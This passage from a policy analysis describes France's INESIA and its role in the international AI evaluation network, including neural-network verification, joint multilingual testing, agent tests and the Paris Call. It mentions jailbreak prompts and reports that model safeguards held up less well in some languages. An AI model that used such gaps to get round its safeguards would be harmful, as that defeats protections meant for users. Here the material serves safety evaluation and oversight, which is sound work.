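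Supporters of verification can reply that many of the systems the AI Act regulates are much smaller and narrower than a chatbot. Lemesle and colleagues present PyRAT as a way to validate networks for use in high-risk systems, and their industrial examples fit that aim. Engineers can also design a network to be easier to verify. In one project, they trained image classifiers this way. The models were 95% accurate, and PyRAT proved more than 90% of the test images robust to small changes. With Airbus, CEA-List helped build a hybrid collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks only in conditions where PyRAT has verified them.

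A model that scores loan applications could be a good candidate too. It may have only a few dozen inputs, and some of the properties people care about are easy to state. One example is that changing the applicant's recorded sex never changes the decision. This property compares two runs of the same network. The 2026 competition introduced a format that can express such comparisons, and PyRAT supports it. Proving the property would not rule out discrimination, because an applicant's job or postcode can stand in for sex.

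This reply becomes weaker as companies build narrow products on top of general-purpose models. A recruitment tool that sends each CV to a large language model has a narrow purpose, but the network behind it is far too big for today's verifiers. An evaluator can still test the tool, for instance by changing the names on the CVs and checking whether the ranking changes.

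## What does France do in the international network of AI institutes?

France works with the other members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to make test results for large language models comparable between countries. Institutes abroad also have to judge these models by testing them, because nobody can yet prove much about how the models behave. Results from two countries are comparable only if both use similar tasks, settings and scoring rules.

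### From Bletchley to San Diego

The network began a year after the first institutes. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries, including France, and the European Union declared that they wanted their institutes to work together. InDiplomacy's article on INESIA's launch, credited to the French foreign ministry, dates the network to the Bletchley Park summit of 2023, but that summit did not create it.

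The network held its founding meeting in San Francisco that November. According to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), the United States became the first chair, and the network was to focus on the risks of AI-generated content, testing foundation models, and assessing the risks of advanced systems.

France joined the network as a founding member two months before it had an institute. The other members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

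The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. After talks in San Diego, the UK government announced the new name and a renewed focus on the science of measurement and evaluation. The UK took over as coordinator and still held that role in 2026.

Dropping the word "safety" probably made it easier for governments with different views on regulation to keep cooperating. Britain and the United States had removed it from their own institutes' names earlier that year. The drawback is that members can agree on how to measure a risk and still disagree about how much of it to accept. The new name suits INESIA, whose own name includes "evaluation", and it narrows the contrast Le Voyer drew between INESIA and institutes focused on security.

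A network that relies on one country to coordinate it may also slow down when that country's priorities change. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank IAPS, suggests joint funding, which could pay for a secretariat and help poorer members take part in working groups.

### How joint testing works

In a joint exercise, the institutes first agree on the tasks, the models and how to mark the answers. Each institute then runs the tests, often in its own language, and they compare the results. Le Voyer told Inria that they also interpret the results together, which brings in different cultural views of questions such as bias.

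Suppose a model refuses to give out a private person's address in English but provides it in French. Its safeguards may be weaker in French. But the translator may also have made the request sound more innocent, or the French team may have used different settings or a stricter marker. If both teams also run the English prompts, any large difference between their English results must come from the set-up or the marking.

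France took part in at least two exercises. The first came shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and France supplied datasets for the cybersecurity tests, according to InDiplomacy.

The language tests covered two open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ten languages, including French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The participants used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. According to the network's account of the exercise, the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and human reviewers found that the reliability of automatic marking varied too.

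Evaluators can use thousands of prompts only because another language model marks the answers. If that model makes more mistakes in French than in English, French speakers have to check a good share of the answers by hand, which is difficult for an institute with few people.

InDiplomacy attributes the cybersecurity data to France without naming the organisation that prepared it. ANSSI is the obvious candidate, but LNE also builds test datasets. Work on the data apparently began before INESIA existed.

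The second exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led tests of whether agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and Britain led tests of their hacking skills. The participants, including France, used tasks from public benchmarks to study the difficulties of running such tests, not to compare models. Small choices about how a test is run matter a great deal with agents. If one institute stops an agent after 20 steps and another lets it continue for 100, the second may find a skill that the first misses.

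### What the institutes agree on

In February 2026 the network published a list of points on which its members agreed and a list of open questions. Both appear in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). They concern automated evaluations, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

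The members agreed on eight points:

- Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they design a test.
- They should describe their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should fit the test conditions to its purpose.
- They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short.
- They should report each evaluation separately.
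- They should make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
- They should estimate uncertainty and design tests whose results hold up in real use.
- They should consider how a system performs in different languages and cultures.

The third point has the largest effect on scores. Someone who wants to know how much a model could help a criminal should use better prompts and extra tools to get its best performance. Evaluators call this elicitation. A tax office that wants to buy a chatbot needs to know how it performs on ordinary questions from staff. The same model can get very different scores in the two tests, and both scores can be valid.

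Most of the list is good scientific practice, and it sets no pass mark. A regulator could still use it to recognise a weak test report, such as one that gives a single score with no estimate of uncertainty.

According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), three members had published papers on the harder, open questions by the time the network met again in Seoul in July 2026.

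| Open question in February 2026 | Institute that wrote about it |
|---|---|
| Should evaluations start from a theory of how a model could cause harm? | None listed |
| What should evaluators prioritise? | INESIA (France) |
| What information should they share? | Canada's institute |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None listed |
| How should they test whole AI systems, and not just models? | Singapore's institute |

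INESIA's paper recommends that evaluators start from the decision their evaluation will inform, asking who will make it and which results would change it. It then recommends running light tests first, going deeper only if these give a reason to, and stating the limits of the work in the report.

This is sensible advice for an institute that borrows its staff, and it would prevent many tests that nobody uses. But light tests can miss dangerous abilities. A model may fail a hacking task at first and succeed once someone gives it better tools, so an evaluator who stops after a quick negative result may wrongly clear it. The method works best when the first test is deliberately easy to trigger, so that most of its mistakes are false alarms.

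INESIA published the paper at least four months before 7 December 2026, when it released what Boursorama described as its first publications. Those were probably the first of a particular kind, such as full reports.

Testing whole systems matters more to France than to most members, because the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to systems. A recruitment tool, for example, combines a language model with instructions, a database of CVs and a screen that shows a manager the ranking. The other parts can introduce errors that a test of the model alone would miss. Singapore's institute recommends using realistic test environments and marking results with a mix of fixed rules, language models and people. INESIA could adopt much of this for its work on the Act.

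The network, abbreviated NAAIMES, also completed its first best-practice guide in time for the Seoul meeting. NAAIMES (2026) argues that businesses and governments will need skilled outside evaluators when deciding how to adopt AI. The guide is for those evaluators and covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, improve elicitation and keep proper logs. The members plan to work on agents next.

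No source shows CEA-List taking part in the network's work. It is not named in the February statement, AISI's account of the Seoul meeting or InDiplomacy's description of the joint tests. Its researchers may have helped one of INESIA's members without being named, but that is a guess. The network's work on automated tests also offers few uses for the mathematical proofs CEA-List is best known for. The institute's study of political bias is closer to the network's work, since it put the same questions to models in six languages.

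### INESIA beside other institutes

Like INESIA, the British and American institutes have no legal personality of their own. AISI is part of Britain's science ministry, and the American institute belongs to NIST, the US standards agency. INESIA differs in relying on four members rather than a single parent organisation.

Other institutes also have more people and money. Britain gave the team that became AISI £100 million in 2023, and by 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. Canada, a fairer comparison, gave its institute C$50 million over five years, or roughly €33 million at the time. That is about two and a half times the budget of the AI Evaluation programme, the only sum France has announced for work close to INESIA's.

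Access to unreleased models may be a more serious gap. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release, and later that year it ran such tests jointly with the British institute. INESIA's launch announcements mentioned no such agreement. An evaluator who finds a flaw before release can ask the developer to fix it. After release, millions of people may already be using the model, and if its weights are public, nobody can recall the copies.

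AISI has also published far more than INESIA about what models can do. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for instance, draws on tests of more than 30 models. INESIA's published contribution to the network is a paper on method, which is comparable to Canada's and Singapore's contributions but smaller than Britain's.

INESIA has some advantages. ANSSI can judge whether a hacking test resembles what real attackers do, and French-speaking evaluators can find failures that a team working in English would miss. The AI Act also makes INESIA's results more likely to have consequences for a company.

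### Working with the European AI Office

For general-purpose models, those consequences depend on the European Commission and its AI Office. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself and impose fines. Its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Engineers from INESIA's members could in principle do this work, which would give them the access that INESIA cannot demand. The Commission would still decide what to do with their findings.

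National and European supervisors both have a role when a company builds a high-risk product on another company's model. For example, a French authority investigating a tool that ranks CVs may need information about the language model behind it. If the authority has tried everything reasonable and still can't get that information, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The Office then has at most 30 days to pass on what is relevant. INESIA could help the authority ask the right questions and interpret the answers.

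European testing of frontier models may already have begun without INESIA. Levy (2026) reported in *ENISA teste Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra, premiers contrôles AI Act* that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI under the AI Act. The report comes from a small news site, so it needs confirmation. If it is right, ENISA was presumably working for the Commission, which has the power to evaluate such models.

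### The Paris Call

France has also tried to get commitments directly from AI companies. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting ended with a declaration, which the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

The signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold test methods and results. They recognised that the International Network can help make methods and results easier to compare.

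Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The commitment to outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives a few chosen evaluators access could therefore keep its promise without changing anything. Another passage commits all signatories to credible, independent third-party evaluation without these conditions, but it relies on safety standards that national authorities would first have to establish or recognise.

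*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considered the declaration too weak. The criticism is fair because the declaration contains no shared limit on risk, no deadline and no penalty. A company could find that its model is dangerous, report this accurately and release it anyway. However, a stricter text might have attracted fewer signatures, and common reporting formats would make it easier to set limits later.

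Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies among the signatories. The Dutch government, which also signed, lists nine countries and nine companies, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and leaving out the company Sakana AI. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral, but not Google, Meta, the United States or China. The Dutch list includes only four of the network's ten members: Britain, Canada, France and Japan.

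The missing companies matter less in the European Union, where the AI Act binds Google and Meta even without their signatures. Mistral's signature may be the most useful one for INESIA. The declaration does not define who counts as a qualified independent evaluator, but a French company that has promised to support outside testing would find it hard to refuse its own country's institute.
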